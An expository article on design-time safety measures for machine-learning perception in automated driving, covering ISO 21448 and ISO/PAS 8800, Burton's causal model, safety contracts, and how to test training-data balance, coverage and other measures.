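# Design-Time Measures Against Machine-Learning Insufficiencies in Driving Perception: Training Data, Scenario Coverage and Ensemble Diversity

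## Machine-learning insufficiencies and how they become driving hazards

A perception network is the part of an automated vehicle's software that turns camera images, radar returns or laser scans into a description of the road. For each image, it may output a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" or "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1, or assign a class to every pixel. Other software then tracks the objects from frame to frame and plans the vehicle's path around them. Most perception networks are deep neural networks (DNNs), long chains of simple calculations whose results depend on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters.

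Developers set those parameters by training the network. In supervised learning, the usual method, they record a large set of images and attach the correct answer, or label, to each. A training procedure runs the images through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows with the disagreement between outputs and labels. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions, the developers freeze the parameters and install the network in the car, where it processes images that no one has labelled.

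Training data therefore serve much of the purpose that a specification serves in ordinary software. An engineer can write down what a brake controller must do for each combination of pedal pressure and wheel speed. No comparable rule exists for images, because nothing in the pixel values marks out a pedestrian. Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), call the pedestrian an emergent phenomenon from the standpoint of the pixels. Developers can still state requirements such as "detect a pedestrian in the road", but Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, shows that this one leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the network must find one, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate. Answers to those questions constrain the output but do not specify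 how to get from pixels to pedestrians. The network has to learn that from the training examples, which only loosely determine what it learns. Two networks can perform equally well by their loss and still have entirely different weaknesses, as Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

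Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) each cover part of the safety problem. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction can come from a random hardware failure, such as radiation flipping a bit in the memory that stores the network's parameters, or from a systematic failure, such as a programming error that swaps the image's colour channels before it reaches the network. In both cases the system departs from its design, and ISO 26262 assumes that the design itself is safe.

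A perception network can miss a pedestrian even when its hardware and code are free of faults. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases. It deals with hazards from functional insufficiencies and excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. The standard distinguishes two kinds of insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the developers asked for, such as an uncommon road sign that no requirement mentions. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the system can technically do, such as the range of a sensor or the accuracy of a classifier. The two are hard to separate in a trained network because the training data is the closest thing the network has to a specification, so a sign missing from the data resembles a gap in the specification.

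ISO acknowledges that these insufficiencies could be called systematic faults, but separating the two is useful in practice because they need different remedies. A code review can find the swapped colour channels but not that the training set contained too few people in wheelchairs. ISO now lists the 2022 edition for revision, and *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends the treatment to AI elements.

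### From a gap in the data to a car that does not brake

Burton's causal model adapts an older idea from dependability engineering, in which a fault leads to an erroneous state, which in turn leads to a failure. In the machine-learning version, limitations in the training data or model architecture cause an insufficiency in the trained model. A triggering condition, meaning some property of the input, exposes the insufficiency and produces an erroneous output. Post-processing software can then catch or compensate for the error. If it does not do so well enough, the whole system can take an unsafe action, and Burton uses "failure" only for this last stage.

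In a hypothetical case, a man in a wheelchair comes out from behind a parked van and crosses the road at dusk. The car's perception software misses him because of how its training data was collected months earlier. Abrecht and colleagues note that wheelchair users are rarer on the road than walking pedestrians, so recordings from ordinary drives will contain few of them. In this hypothetical dataset, nearly all of those few appear in full daylight. The trained network therefore responds strongly to upright walking figures and weakly to low, seated ones. This weakness is the insufficiency, and it may stay hidden through thousands of kilometres. The combination of dusk, wheelchair and van is the triggering condition. The network gives the man a confidence score of 0.3, and the software leaves him out of the list of objects because it discards everything below 0.5.

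Whether he is now in danger depends on the software downstream. A tracker can carry a known object through a few frames in which the detector loses it, but the detector never registered this man, so the tracker has no object to carry forward. A check for implausible movement fails for the same reason. Burton observes that false negatives may need a separate algorithm with separate input, such as radar data that show where the camera network could have missed something. If the car has no such check, or the van's radar reflection swamps the man's, the planner treats the road as empty and does not brake. He is harmed only if he is in the car's path and nobody regains control in time. ISO treats these conditions as contributing factors, not as the source of the harm.

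The missed man is a false negative, because an object is present and the network reports none. In a false positive, the network reports an object that isn't there. Lowering the confidence threshold can reduce false negatives but tends to add false positives. A threshold of 0.25 would have kept the detection of the man, but also many false detections caused by shadows and posters. False positives are dangerous too. In ISO's example of a triggering condition, which is close to a false positive, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. Standard scores usually weigh errors regardless of their consequences. Abrecht and colleagues observe that labeling a person as road is worse than labeling a bus as a truck, and that cross-entropy, a common classification loss, does not reflect the difference.

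Not every output error becomes a hazard. In another of their examples, a network encounters a type of road sign that was missing from its training data and requires the car to stop. If the network mistakes it for a different sign that also requires stopping, the output is wrong but the car still behaves safely. They also warn that the same erroneous output can have quite different causes. The missed wheelchair user might result from a gap in the data, sensor noise, or an adversarial patch, which is a pattern designed to disrupt the network. Adding images of wheelchairs would address only the gap in the data. The main argument for analysing causes is that developers cannot tell from a count of misses which of these problems to fix.

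Burton proposes analysing insufficiencies in two directions. The first analysis starts from possible insufficiencies and their causes and identifies what would suppress them. The second starts from failures found in validation and traces them to their origins. Both have to account for exacerbating factors. Some classes of training data may be impossible to obtain in quantity, and developers often cannot explain why a network produced a particular output, which especially hampers the second analysis.

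### The safety contract

To say that a system is safe enough, developers need a definition of correct behaviour that does not list every input. Burton uses a contract. It has assumptions *A* about the circumstances and guarantees *G* about the output, and in its strict form it requires that

for every input *i*: if *A*(*i*) holds, then *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) holds,

where *M*(*i*) is the output of the machine-learning system, post-processing included. For a pedestrian detector the assumptions might be a clean lens and a speed below 50 km/h. The guarantees might be that the system reports every pedestrian within 40 metres who is at least half visible, and never loses the same person for more than three frames in a row.

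No one can prove this for all possible images. The probabilistic form asks for less. Let *P*(*i*) be the probability of meeting input *i* in operation. Then the requirement is

(sum of *P*(*i*) over inputs that satisfy both *A* and *G*) ÷ (sum of *P*(*i*) over inputs that satisfy *A*) ≥ *AC*,

with *AC*, the acceptance criterion, as the lowest tolerable probability that the system keeps its guarantees when the assumptions hold. The choice of guarantees matters as much as the number. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of every thousand. If the misses fall singly and at random, a tracker can bridge them. If they cluster, so that one person goes unseen for two full seconds, the average is the same and the car may hit her. Burton accordingly allows for guarantees on how errors are distributed, such as a cap on successive errors, beside guarantees on their average rate.

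Nobody knows *P*. Developers first narrow the question by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they design the system to function. SAE International's vocabulary for driving automation mentions environment, geography, time of day, and features of the traffic and roadway. An ODD such as "motorways in Germany, daylight, no snow" specifies which conditions count, but not how often each combination of them occurs. Abrecht and colleagues add that an ODD can only be a coarse description in human terms, while the network receives pixels, whose possible combinations are practically infinite. Developers have only samples, which may differ systematically from the roads the car will drive. Rare events are the hardest to sample, and some are severe enough to matter as much as common ones.

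The data distribution also changes over time, as seasons change and sensors age. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets, so a network would generally classify their riders as pedestrians.

In practice developers substitute a measured failure rate, which is the number of test inputs that satisfy *A* and violate *G*, divided by the number that satisfy *A*. They then check that one minus this rate exceeds *AC*. Because every test input counts equally, the result depends heavily on the mix of conditions in the test set. Suppose a detector violates *G* on 0.1% of daylight images and 5% of images from rainy nights. On a test set with 1% rainy nights and 99% daylight, the failure rate is about 0.15%. In a city where rainy nights make up 10% of driving and daylight the rest, the same network's failure rate is 0.59%, about four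 times as high. The detector would meet an acceptance criterion of 99.5% in the first case but not in the second.

Burton advises choosing test inputs that reflect the expected distribution in the ODD, while also ensuring that the tests can expose failures, for instance by including edge cases. These aims can conflict. A test set that over-represents rainy nights is better at finding weaknesses, but its raw failure rate no longer estimates the rate on the road. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) reports experiments in which single point estimates of common metrics tended to overstate a model's performance, which suggests that developers who rely on a single figure may be too optimistic.

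### Measures in development and measures on the road

Developers can intervene at two broad points in the causal chain. They take design-time measures before deployment to make insufficiencies rarer or smaller. Operation-time measures work in the running vehicle and detect or compensate for the errors that remain. In their survey of the field, Mohseni and colleagues (2021) similarly distinguish inherently safe models and improvements to performance and robustness from run-time error detection.

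Burton's design-time measures include redefining the operating context, choosing a suitable learning technique, setting criteria for the training data and optimising the architecture. In the worked example of pedestrian detection, they include a balanced training set, adversarial training and temperature scaling. These measures and the operation-time measures from Burton's general discussion act as follows.

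| Measure | When it acts | What it does for pedestrian detection |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced training set | Development | Gives rare kinds of pedestrian a larger share of the examples |
| Adversarial training | Development | Exposes the network to small, deliberately harmful changes in the image |
| Temperature scaling | Fitted in development, applied in the car | Brings confidence scores closer to the real frequency of correct detections |
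| Out-of-distribution detection | Operation | Flags images unlike the training data, so that later software can suppress the output |
| Plausibility check | Operation | Rejects impossible results, such as a pedestrian who jumps ten metres between frames |
| Redundant calculation | Operation | Uses radar, for example, to find places where the camera network may have missed someone |
| Lower speed in bad weather | Operation | Makes certain errors less likely and less harmful |

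Balancing matters because ordinary training minimises the average loss, which weights every example equally. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, a network that misses every wheelchair user loses only 0.1 percentage points of its overall detection rate. Safety engineers usually calculate risk as exposure times severity, but an unweighted average reflects only exposure. Developers can account for severity by weighting some errors more heavily in the loss or by showing the network certain examples more often. Abrecht and colleagues caution that adding data for under-represented cases may affect performance on the rest, and that these side effects can go undetected in testing.

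Where real examples are scarce, developers often use augmentation. They copy existing images, add blur, noise or artificial rain or change the brightness, and keep the original labels. The method is inexpensive and can make a model less sensitive to the alterations included. But if the alterations are unrealistic, for example if artificial rain does not look like rain seen through the car's own camera, the training data become less like the target domain, which Abrecht and colleagues count as a safety concern in its own right.

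Adversarial training is a harsher relative of augmentation. For each training image *x* with label *y*, an algorithm searches for the small change *δ*, within a size limit *ε*, that raises the loss *L* the most. The developers then train the parameters *θ* on the altered image, so that the procedure as a whole seeks

the *θ* that minimises the average of max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*), with the maximum over all *δ* no larger than *ε*,

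where *f* is the network. It targets brittleness, the tendency of DNNs to change their output sharply after a change in the image that leaves its meaning intact. The benefit does not automatically extend beyond the kind of change used in the search. Adversarial training can worsen performance on ordinary images, and Abrecht and colleagues cite evidence that it can reduce robustness to some natural corruptions. For a car that meets fog every week and an attacker almost never, that could be a poor exchange.

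Temperature scaling is a calibration method. A detector is well calibrated if its confidence scores match its success rate, so that about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Without correction, DNNs are usually not well calibrated. Before the network converts its raw class scores *z* into confidences, temperature scaling divides them by one constant *T*, so that class *k* receives exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*). Developers choose *T* on images held back from training, and a value above 1 reduces excessive confidence. Scaling does not change the ranking of classes for a given object, so it does not make the network better at recognizing wheelchairs, for example. It does give the fusion software more accurate confidence scores for weighing the camera against the radar. However, calibration degrades on inputs from outside the training distribution, where it would help most.

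Operation-time measures detect errors that the network still makes. Burton expresses their strength as diagnostic coverage, the proportion of a given class of errors that they detect. If the network misses one pedestrian in a thousand and a radar check recovers 90% of those misses, one pedestrian in ten thousand is still missed. The 90% has to hold for the particular misses that the network makes, so Burton asks for a separate argument for each class of error. A check that works well for people on open road but poorly for people beside parked vans would have been unlikely to detect the man in the wheelchair.

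An ensemble has features of both design-time and operation-time measures. It consists of several trained networks whose outputs the system combines by averaging or voting. It runs in the car, uses computing power on every frame, and can outvote an error as it occurs, so it resembles the redundant calculations on Burton's operation-time list. But whether the vote helps depends on choices made in development: how many members there are, which data and architectures they have, and how their developers make them differ. Any blind spot the members share is already present when the car goes on the road. It therefore makes sense to judge the composition of an ensemble as a design-time measure and the method of combination as an operation-time one.

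Of all these measures, training data, scenario coverage and ensemble diversity merit the closest examination. The data and the range of conditions they cover limit what any network can learn, and later calibration cannot make up for a type of pedestrian missing from the data. Ensemble diversity determines whether several networks fail on the same inputs, and therefore whether a second network adds protection or only more computation.

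Burton's model places each of these measures in the chain but does not quantify its effect. The model is a conceptual framework, and the paper tests none of the measures experimentally. Burton criticises machine-learning researchers for tending to optimise single properties of models, which leaves it unclear whether the gains would ever add up to an acceptable level of safety. Burton argues that those who propose a method must show that it lowers the overall rate of safety-related failures as well as improving the property it targets.

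## How the rigour and the effect of a design-time measure are assessed

Burton's requirement that a method lower the overall rate of safety-related failures is hard to meet for a design-time measure. Developers usually apply many such measures at once and train a single network on the result. They test the network on far fewer scenes than it will process on the road, and because DNNs are brittle, a good result on one scene is weak evidence of how the network will perform on another. Developers often cannot determine how much any one measure contributed. They can much more easily assess how carefully they applied it, for example by counting the labels that a second person checked or the combinations of weather and light in the images.

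Rigour is how thoroughly and systematically developers applied a measure. Effectiveness is the reduction in safety-relevant errors that the measure causes. An auditor can judge rigour from the project's records and the dataset. Judging effectiveness requires comparing networks trained with and without the measure.

A dataset can pass a check of rigour without any evidence that the network improved. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a traffic-sign detector and requires an equal number of training samples for each sign. The roughly 52,000 images, recorded in Germany, contain too few caution signs for certain kinds of wildlife and far more speed limits than necessary. In the example, the developers merge the wildlife signs into one class and leave out some of the speed limits. This balances the dataset but adds no pictures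 of wildlife signs. Merging may still help, since the network no longer has to tell those signs apart, but the balance figure would improve by the same amount either way.

A measure can also work without much rigour. Suppose a developer adds a few thousand night images from an old project, with no record of how they were chosen or labelled, and missed detections at night fall by half. The effect is real, but nobody can tell which images helped or whether the next batch will have the same effect.

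Safety engineers have long accepted rigour in place of a measured failure rate for conventional software. Under ISO 26262, they rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well those people can control it. The rating gives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, which determines the methods developers should use. Relying on these methods is reasonable partly because they target well-understood defects, such as a division by zero, which static analysis of the code can find. Machine learning lacks this justification, and according to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, the industry had no consensus in 2023 on which methods suffice to evaluate a network in a safety-critical role.

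### From careful work to fewer failures

Without a direct measurement, developers usually argue in four steps:

1. The measure addresses a real cause of the insufficiency.
2. The developers applied it thoroughly.
3. Thorough application makes the insufficiency rarer or smaller.
4. A rarer or smaller insufficiency leads to fewer safety-relevant failures.

Records of rigour support only step 2, and each of the others can fail separately.

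To show that a measure addresses a real cause, developers need some analysis of why the network errs. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning for Highly Automated Driving Functions* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) examines a small network trained on CityPersons, a public dataset of pedestrians in street scenes. It analyses the network's feature maps, the internal grids of values that show where in an image a learned pattern occurs. On 383 images from Munich, ten maps responded mainly to the lower body. They were active in 80% to 85% of cases when the lower body was visible, and in 5% to 25% when the researchers masked the lower half of each detected pedestrian. A developer could reasonably suspect from this that the network depends on legs and will struggle with people behind parked cars or pushchairs. The experiment does not prove this, because the published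 figures describe activity inside the network, not missed pedestrians.

Forming such a suspicion takes less effort with visual analytics. For example, an analyst can plot each pedestrian's height in pixels against detection quality, then select the tall pedestrians that the network detected badly. If many of them are riding bicycles, the analyst has a hypothesis about cyclists to test. However, performance usually depends on a combination of properties, so plotting one property at a time can mislead.

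Thoroughness is the easiest step to document. *Addressing uncertainty* lists evidence such as a specification of the dataset's desired properties, a data selection policy, a balance check and an analysis of how well the data cover the input space. But such records contain only the attributes someone chose to record. A reviewer cannot tell from a log of weather and time of day that every wheelchair user in the dataset crossed the same car park. The labels may also be wrong, and manual labelling errors can affect some classes much more than others.

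Step 3 requires comparing trained networks, but developers often assume the result instead. Five thousand extra images of wheelchair users in full daylight, even if impeccably collected and labelled, may do little for a network that already detects wheelchair users in daylight but misses them at dusk.

A network that scores better does not necessarily make the car safer. In Hawkins's example, safety engineers start from the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. From this they derive a requirement that the network detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. They then translate this requirement, together with others on false detections and position, into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are right and how well its boxes fit. Each translation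 can lose information. The 95% figure, for example, does not distinguish scattered misses, which a tracker can bridge, from a sign that the detector misses in every frame. Mean average precision can also rise because the detector makes fewer false reports, even if it finds no more stop signs.

Burton and colleagues express the required link formally. Let *S* be a sample of inputs that meet the assumptions *A* of the safety contract, and let *E*(*S*) be a number computed from it, such as the share of tests passed. The number is useful evidence if

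*E*(*S*) > measurement target implies *P*(*G* holds, given that *A* holds) > required performance,

where *G* stands for the contract's guarantees. They ask developers to justify four things: that the sample can reveal the relevant faults, that it represents the input domain, that the measurement correlates with performance under the contract, and that the result extends to the whole domain, including triggering conditions nobody has identified.

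Ordinary test datasets do only moderately well on these points. Errors found on realistic images are clearly relevant, but a good overall score can hide a systematic weakness such as the dependence on legs. The test images are also likely to share the biases of the training images. Burton and colleagues assess a method that searches for adversarial changes around particular images and find its correlation with overall performance unclear. *E* could also be a balance score or a percentage of labels checked. Neither directly measures the network's output, so its link to performance under the contract needs more justification than a test result does.

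### Four categories of evidence

The evidence for an assurance argument, the structured case that the system is acceptably safe, falls into four categories that follow the causal chain from the data to the failure.

| Category | Example for a pedestrian detector | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Residual failure rates | Share of pedestrians within 40 metres that the detector misses on test images | Tests sample a tiny part of the input space |
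| Evaluation of insufficiencies | Loss of detections when engineers add blur, noise or rain to the images | Results apply to the chosen changes only |
| Design-time controls | Share of labels checked, or of required conditions present in the training data | Figures often show rigour and leave the effect open |
| Operation-time controls | Share of unfamiliar images that a monitor flags in the car | The result depends on what engineers count as unfamiliar |

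A failure rate depends on how closely engineers require a predicted box to fit the true one. They usually measure fit by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If engineers raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, some detections become misses although the network has not changed. They therefore need to justify the threshold, and also state which misses matter most. Some researchers have proposed metrics that weight each error by distance, speed and potential damage, but no weighting has become standard.

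The categories support different steps of the argument. An evaluation of insufficiencies can show that the network is weak at dusk, which gives developers a reason to collect dusk images. A design-time metric can confirm that they collected them. To show that the images helped, developers have to compare the failure rates or insufficiencies of a network trained with the new images against those of one trained without them. Measuring only the final network shows how well it performs, but not whether the new images improved it.

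### Evidence workstreams

Machine-learning specialists seldom know what a safety assessor needs, and safety engineers seldom know which experiments are feasible. An evidence workstream is a procedure that puts both groups to work on the same measure. It has four roles:

- The method developer implements the measure, specifies the data it requires and defines metrics for it.
- The data engineer builds and maintains the dataset and estimates what it covers.
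- The test engineer designs the tests of effectiveness and specifies the data for them.
- The safety engineer checks that the measure and the results are valid, and uses them as evidence in the assurance argument.

The group keeps a catalogue of possible measures for each insufficiency. For missed wheelchair users at dusk, the measures might include new recordings, synthetic images and a heavier weight on such cases in the loss. Method developers and safety engineers rank the candidates. The test engineer then designs a test, and the method developer and safety engineer agree on metrics that reflect safety. The data engineer checks whether the dataset can yield a statistically significant result, so that the group can stop a bad experiment early. For example, if the test data contain only 60 wheelchair users at dusk, a fall from 12 misses to 8 could easily be chance.

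The team implements the measure and compares it with the alternatives only after these preparations. If the measure works well enough, the team adds it to the system and includes the results in the assurance argument. If not, the team combines it with other measures and tests again, or takes the next one from the catalogue. The team may also have to revise the safety requirements or add a component elsewhere in the car.

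The procedure's main strength is that people specify the test before they see the result. One weakness is that the method developer, who has a stake in the outcome, also runs the tests and helps choose the metrics. Another is that trying one measure after another makes a false success more likely. If a team tests ten useless measures and accepts any result that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The team can guard against this by repeating the successful test on data it has not used in any earlier round.

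### What a test of effectiveness requires

Assessing a design-time measure requires a fair baseline. If developers add 10,000 images of wheelchair users to a training set of 100,000 and the new network does better than the old one, the cause may be the images of wheelchair users or simply the larger dataset. The baseline should also receive 10,000 extra images, chosen at random from ordinary drives. Both networks should get the same amount of training and tuning, because a team that tries thirty settings for its new method and one for the baseline will tend to find an improvement even if the method doesn't work.

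Training one network with the measure and one without it is not enough to assess the measure's effect. Training starts from random parameter values and presents the images in random order, so the same procedure produces a somewhat different network each time. In a hypothetical test, five baseline networks miss 4.6%, 4.9%, 5.0%, 5.1% and 5.4% of pedestrians on rainy nights. Five networks trained with the measure miss 4.3%, 4.4%, 4.6%, 4.8% and 4.9%. On average, the measure lowers the miss rate by 0.4 percentage points, but a developer who trained only one network of each kind could have seen anything from an improvement of 1.1 points to a deterioration of 0.3. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from about zero to 0.8 points, so even with ten networks there is some doubt about whether the measure has any effect.

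The limited number of test images adds a separate uncertainty. With 2,000 pedestrians and a miss rate of 5%, the margin of error on one network's rate is about one percentage point, more than twice the difference that the developers hope to detect. They can compare the networks more precisely by testing both on the same pedestrians and counting those that only one network misses. If the baseline alone misses 30 and the new network alone misses 22, the difference is again 0.4 points, but such a split is quite likely even if the two networks are equally good. The uncertainty is larger if many of the pedestrians come from the same few drives, because their images resemble each other. Analysts can allow for this by resampling whole drives instead of single images when they compute the confidence interval. Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes far more test data than comparing two networks.

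Results for each scenario matter because an average can mislead. For example, a measure might halve the share of wheelchair users missed, from 20% to 10%, but raise the share of other pedestrians missed from 1.0% to 1.1%. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, the overall miss rate rises from about 1.02% to 1.11%. A team that looks only at the overall rate would reject the measure, while one that looks only at wheelchair users would adopt it without noticing the added misses among other pedestrians. Whether to adopt the measure depends on how dangerous those added misses are. *Addressing uncertainty* calls for a related check that updating a network already on the road to improve one property does not degrade others unacceptably.

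Finally, the developers need test data that played no part in any earlier decision. Hawkins describes three datasets. The developers train many candidate networks on the first and compare them on the second, an internal test set. They choose a network for which every candidate with fewer false positives has more false negatives, and vice versa. Because they pick the best of many, its score on the internal test set will tend to overstate its performance. People outside the development team therefore create a third dataset for verification. They do not balance it the way the developers balanced the training data, and they add difficult combinations such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light.

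Even a separate verification dataset can share a weakness with the training data. In Hawkins's example, the developers use simple mathematical models to add synthetic fog to training images, and the verifiers also simulate fog with artificial haze. The chosen network keeps its average precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. If the two kinds of artificial fog are similar, that result may partly reflect training on similar images, and the network could perform worse in real fog. Hawkins assesses the rigour of the balancing and the synthetic images by checking them against the data requirements. Testing their effect would require training a second network without them.

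Such tests are probably uncommon mainly because they require so much computation. Measures can overlap, so that two together achieve little more than either alone. To study every combination of ten measures, a team would have to train 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of network. It could instead train only a network with all ten measures and ten versions that each omit one, but five runs of each would still make 55 networks. Smaller networks or shorter training would reduce the computation, but the team would then have to assume that the effect carries over to the network in the car.

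### How much confidence a claim deserves

An assurance argument can look complete and still depend on doubtful assertions. *Addressing uncertainty* adopts a method that separates the argument for safety from the argument for confidence in it. The confidence argument covers three kinds of assertion. Asserted context is the background information and assumptions behind a claim. Asserted solution is the evidence for the claim, which has to be trustworthy and appropriate. Asserted inference is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For each assertion, the developers must give grounds for believing it, identify the remaining doubts and show that they are too small to cause concern.

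*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* grades uncertainty using a four-level hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow. At level 1, uncertainty is randomness in the world, which analysts measure as variance. Level 2 concerns the degree of belief that the evidence justifies, often expressed as a confidence interval. Level 3 concerns whether the evidence is complete. At level 4, people cannot assume they understand the structure that produces the outcomes. A second scale rates the severity of the uncertainty at each level, from certainty through mild and severe uncertainty to ignorance. An argument deserves high confidence if the uncertainty is no worse than mild at all four levels.

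The paper's evidence about datasets includes a balance check, but the paper applies the full analysis to other claims, such as the effectiveness of out-of-distribution detection. A full analysis of the claim "the training set is balanced" could proceed as follows.

| Assertion | What has to be true | Main doubt | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The developers listed the types of pedestrian and the light conditions that matter | Level 4: they may have overlooked a type | Observations from the road, or a narrower ODD |
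| Solution | The counts are right and the examples differ from each other | Levels 2 and 3: wrong labels, repeated scenes, an incomplete audit | Random audits, and counts of distinct people and drives |
| Inference | Equal numbers lead to a network that serves all types acceptably | Levels 3 and 4: the relation between numbers and misses is uncertain | A test of effectiveness for each type |

The claim is too vague to assess until the developers define "balanced". They might list eight types of pedestrian and three light conditions, and require at least 5,000 labelled examples of each of the 24 combinations. The context fails if a ninth type matters, perhaps riders of electric scooters, and counting examples of the other eight will not reveal the omission. For the related problem of defining a pedestrian, the paper suggests changing the requirement so that the network must detect every obstacle,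 human or not. Whether the car brakes would then depend less on the list of types, although the developers would still need varied examples.

A label audit can quantify uncertainty in the evidence. If auditors check 1,000 random labels and find 30 wrong, the error rate probably lies between 2% and 4%, which is mild uncertainty (level 2). But if the auditors drew only daylight images, the evidence is incomplete (level 3), and a larger daylight sample would narrow the interval but still leave out other lighting conditions. The evidence is incomplete in the same way if the 5,000 images of wheelchair users at dusk show the same 40 people repeatedly.

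The inference from balanced data to safety is the weakest part of the argument. Some types of pedestrian are harder to detect than others, so equal numbers of examples need not produce equal miss rates. The detector may need many more examples of a seated person half hidden by a van than of a person walking in the open. Developers can determine whether 5,000 is enough only from the results of trained networks. The balance claim may therefore be true and still give little support to the claim that the detector is safe.

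This method gives no overall confidence score. Other researchers have tried to calculate one, for example with Bayesian inference, but the calculation requires reliable confidence values for each part of the argument, and those values also depend on judgement.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full International Standard. Clause 10 covers the selection of AI technologies and of architectural and development measures, and clause 11 covers data.

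Hawkins lists ISO requirements for choosing measures. Developers must justify the selected technology, define sufficient measures to meet the AI safety requirements and reduce the risk from remaining errors. They must also argue that the chosen combination of measures is effective, so having the measures in place is not enough. However, the argument is required only for the combination, and it need not be based on an experiment. The requirements that Hawkins reproduces include neither a minimum effect nor a baseline network.

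The requirements on data are more procedural. Developers must define a lifecycle for each dataset, from gathering through verification to maintenance. They must analyse which data shortcomings could lead to a violation of a safety requirement, find their root causes and specify countermeasures. They must also be able to trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement, which helps with the first step of the argument because a team has to say which hazard a data measure addresses. Most of the remaining obligations concern rigour. Hawkins's own data requirements cover relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, the same criteria as the AMLAS guidance.

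ISO devotes separate subclauses to categories of evidence, the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and evaluation of the assurance argument. An annex in ISO's draft of August 2024 gives example confidence arguments for context, inference and evidence, the same division as in *Addressing uncertainty*. This resemblance is not independent confirmation, because Burton is a convenor of the ISO working group on AI safety in road vehicles, according to the University of York's *Professor Simon Burton*, and Hawkins, who co-wrote the 2019 paper with him, sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's work.

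ISO already lists the specification for revision. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements, as projects for full International Standards. Part 2 was still at the proposal stage in March 2026. It will contain requirements for any AI technology and leave the details of particular methods, such as machine learning, to later parts, so more specific requirements for training data may not appear until then.

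Guidance on measurement could come from two technical reports planned in the same working group, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. DIN, the German standards institute, lists both as begun on 2 June 2026.

### The objection that rigour metrics reward paperwork

If assessors accept a balance or coverage score as evidence of safety, developers have a reason to raise the score with as little work as possible. Suppose a dataset covers 18 of the 24 combinations of pedestrian type and light, or 75%, because it has no examples of six of the eight types at dusk. If the developers merge dusk with night, where all eight types appear, the dataset covers 16 of 16 combinations, or 100%, without a single new image. The records then no longer show the gap that would lead the car to miss the man in the wheelchair. Preparing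 the documents also takes time that the team could spend training a baseline and testing whether its measures work.

Defenders of rigour metrics can answer that a test of effectiveness is hard to interpret without them. If new dusk images bring no improvement, the team needs to know whether dusk images are useless or whether a third of them were mislabelled. Good records also let other engineers repeat a success and trace a later failure to its origin. Some failures are so rare that no practical test would show a reduction. For those, the best available evidence may be that the team carefully applied a measure that worked in more common cases.

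This answer shows that rigour is worth recording, but not that a high score means a safer car. Showing the latter would require comparing many networks and finding that those with better scores fail less often, the correlation Burton and colleagues ask for. Neither their pedestrian experiment nor Hawkins's example measures it. Assessors can limit gaming by requiring developers to fix their categories before counting and to explain any categories they merge later. They can also ask for at least one controlled test of each important measure, on a scenario common enough to give a clear result.

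## What makes training data adequate for a driving task

Fixing the categories in advance makes a coverage score harder to inflate, but developers still have to decide what the data should contain and how good the labels must be. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, gives them a vocabulary for this. It takes engineers through six stages, from defining what the machine-learning component must do to installing it in the vehicle, and each stage produces evidence for the safety case. The third stage covers data. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe four properties that the data should have:

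- Relevance is the extent to which the data represent the environment and the vehicle in which the network will run.
- Completeness is the extent to which the data include every feature of the operating domain that could affect the network, such as each level of rain, for all classes of object.
- Balance concerns the number of examples in each class.
- Accuracy concerns errors and variations in recording, preprocessing and labelling that could stop the network from meeting its safety requirements.

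A dataset can lack any one of these four properties and still have the other three, even though their everyday meanings overlap. The examples below are for a pedestrian detector in a city car.

| Property | A dataset that fails on this property alone |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The scenes, numbers and labels are right, but the camera sat three metres up on a bus |
| Completeness | There are 5,000 wheelchair users and 5,000 walkers, but no wheelchair users at dusk |
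| Balance | Every type of pedestrian appears in every light, but there are 50,000 walkers and 40 wheelchair users |
| Accuracy | The right scenes appear in the right numbers, but the labellers overlooked one in ten people behind parked cars |

Completeness and balance are the properties easiest to confuse. Forty wheelchair users spread over daylight, dusk and night satisfy a completeness requirement that every combination be present, but the dataset is still unbalanced if they contribute almost nothing to the average loss. A relevance requirement restricts what may enter the dataset, while a completeness requirement lists what must be in it. One photograph of a British stop sign would satisfy the relevance requirement that all signs in the data be British, even if the dataset contained no other signs.

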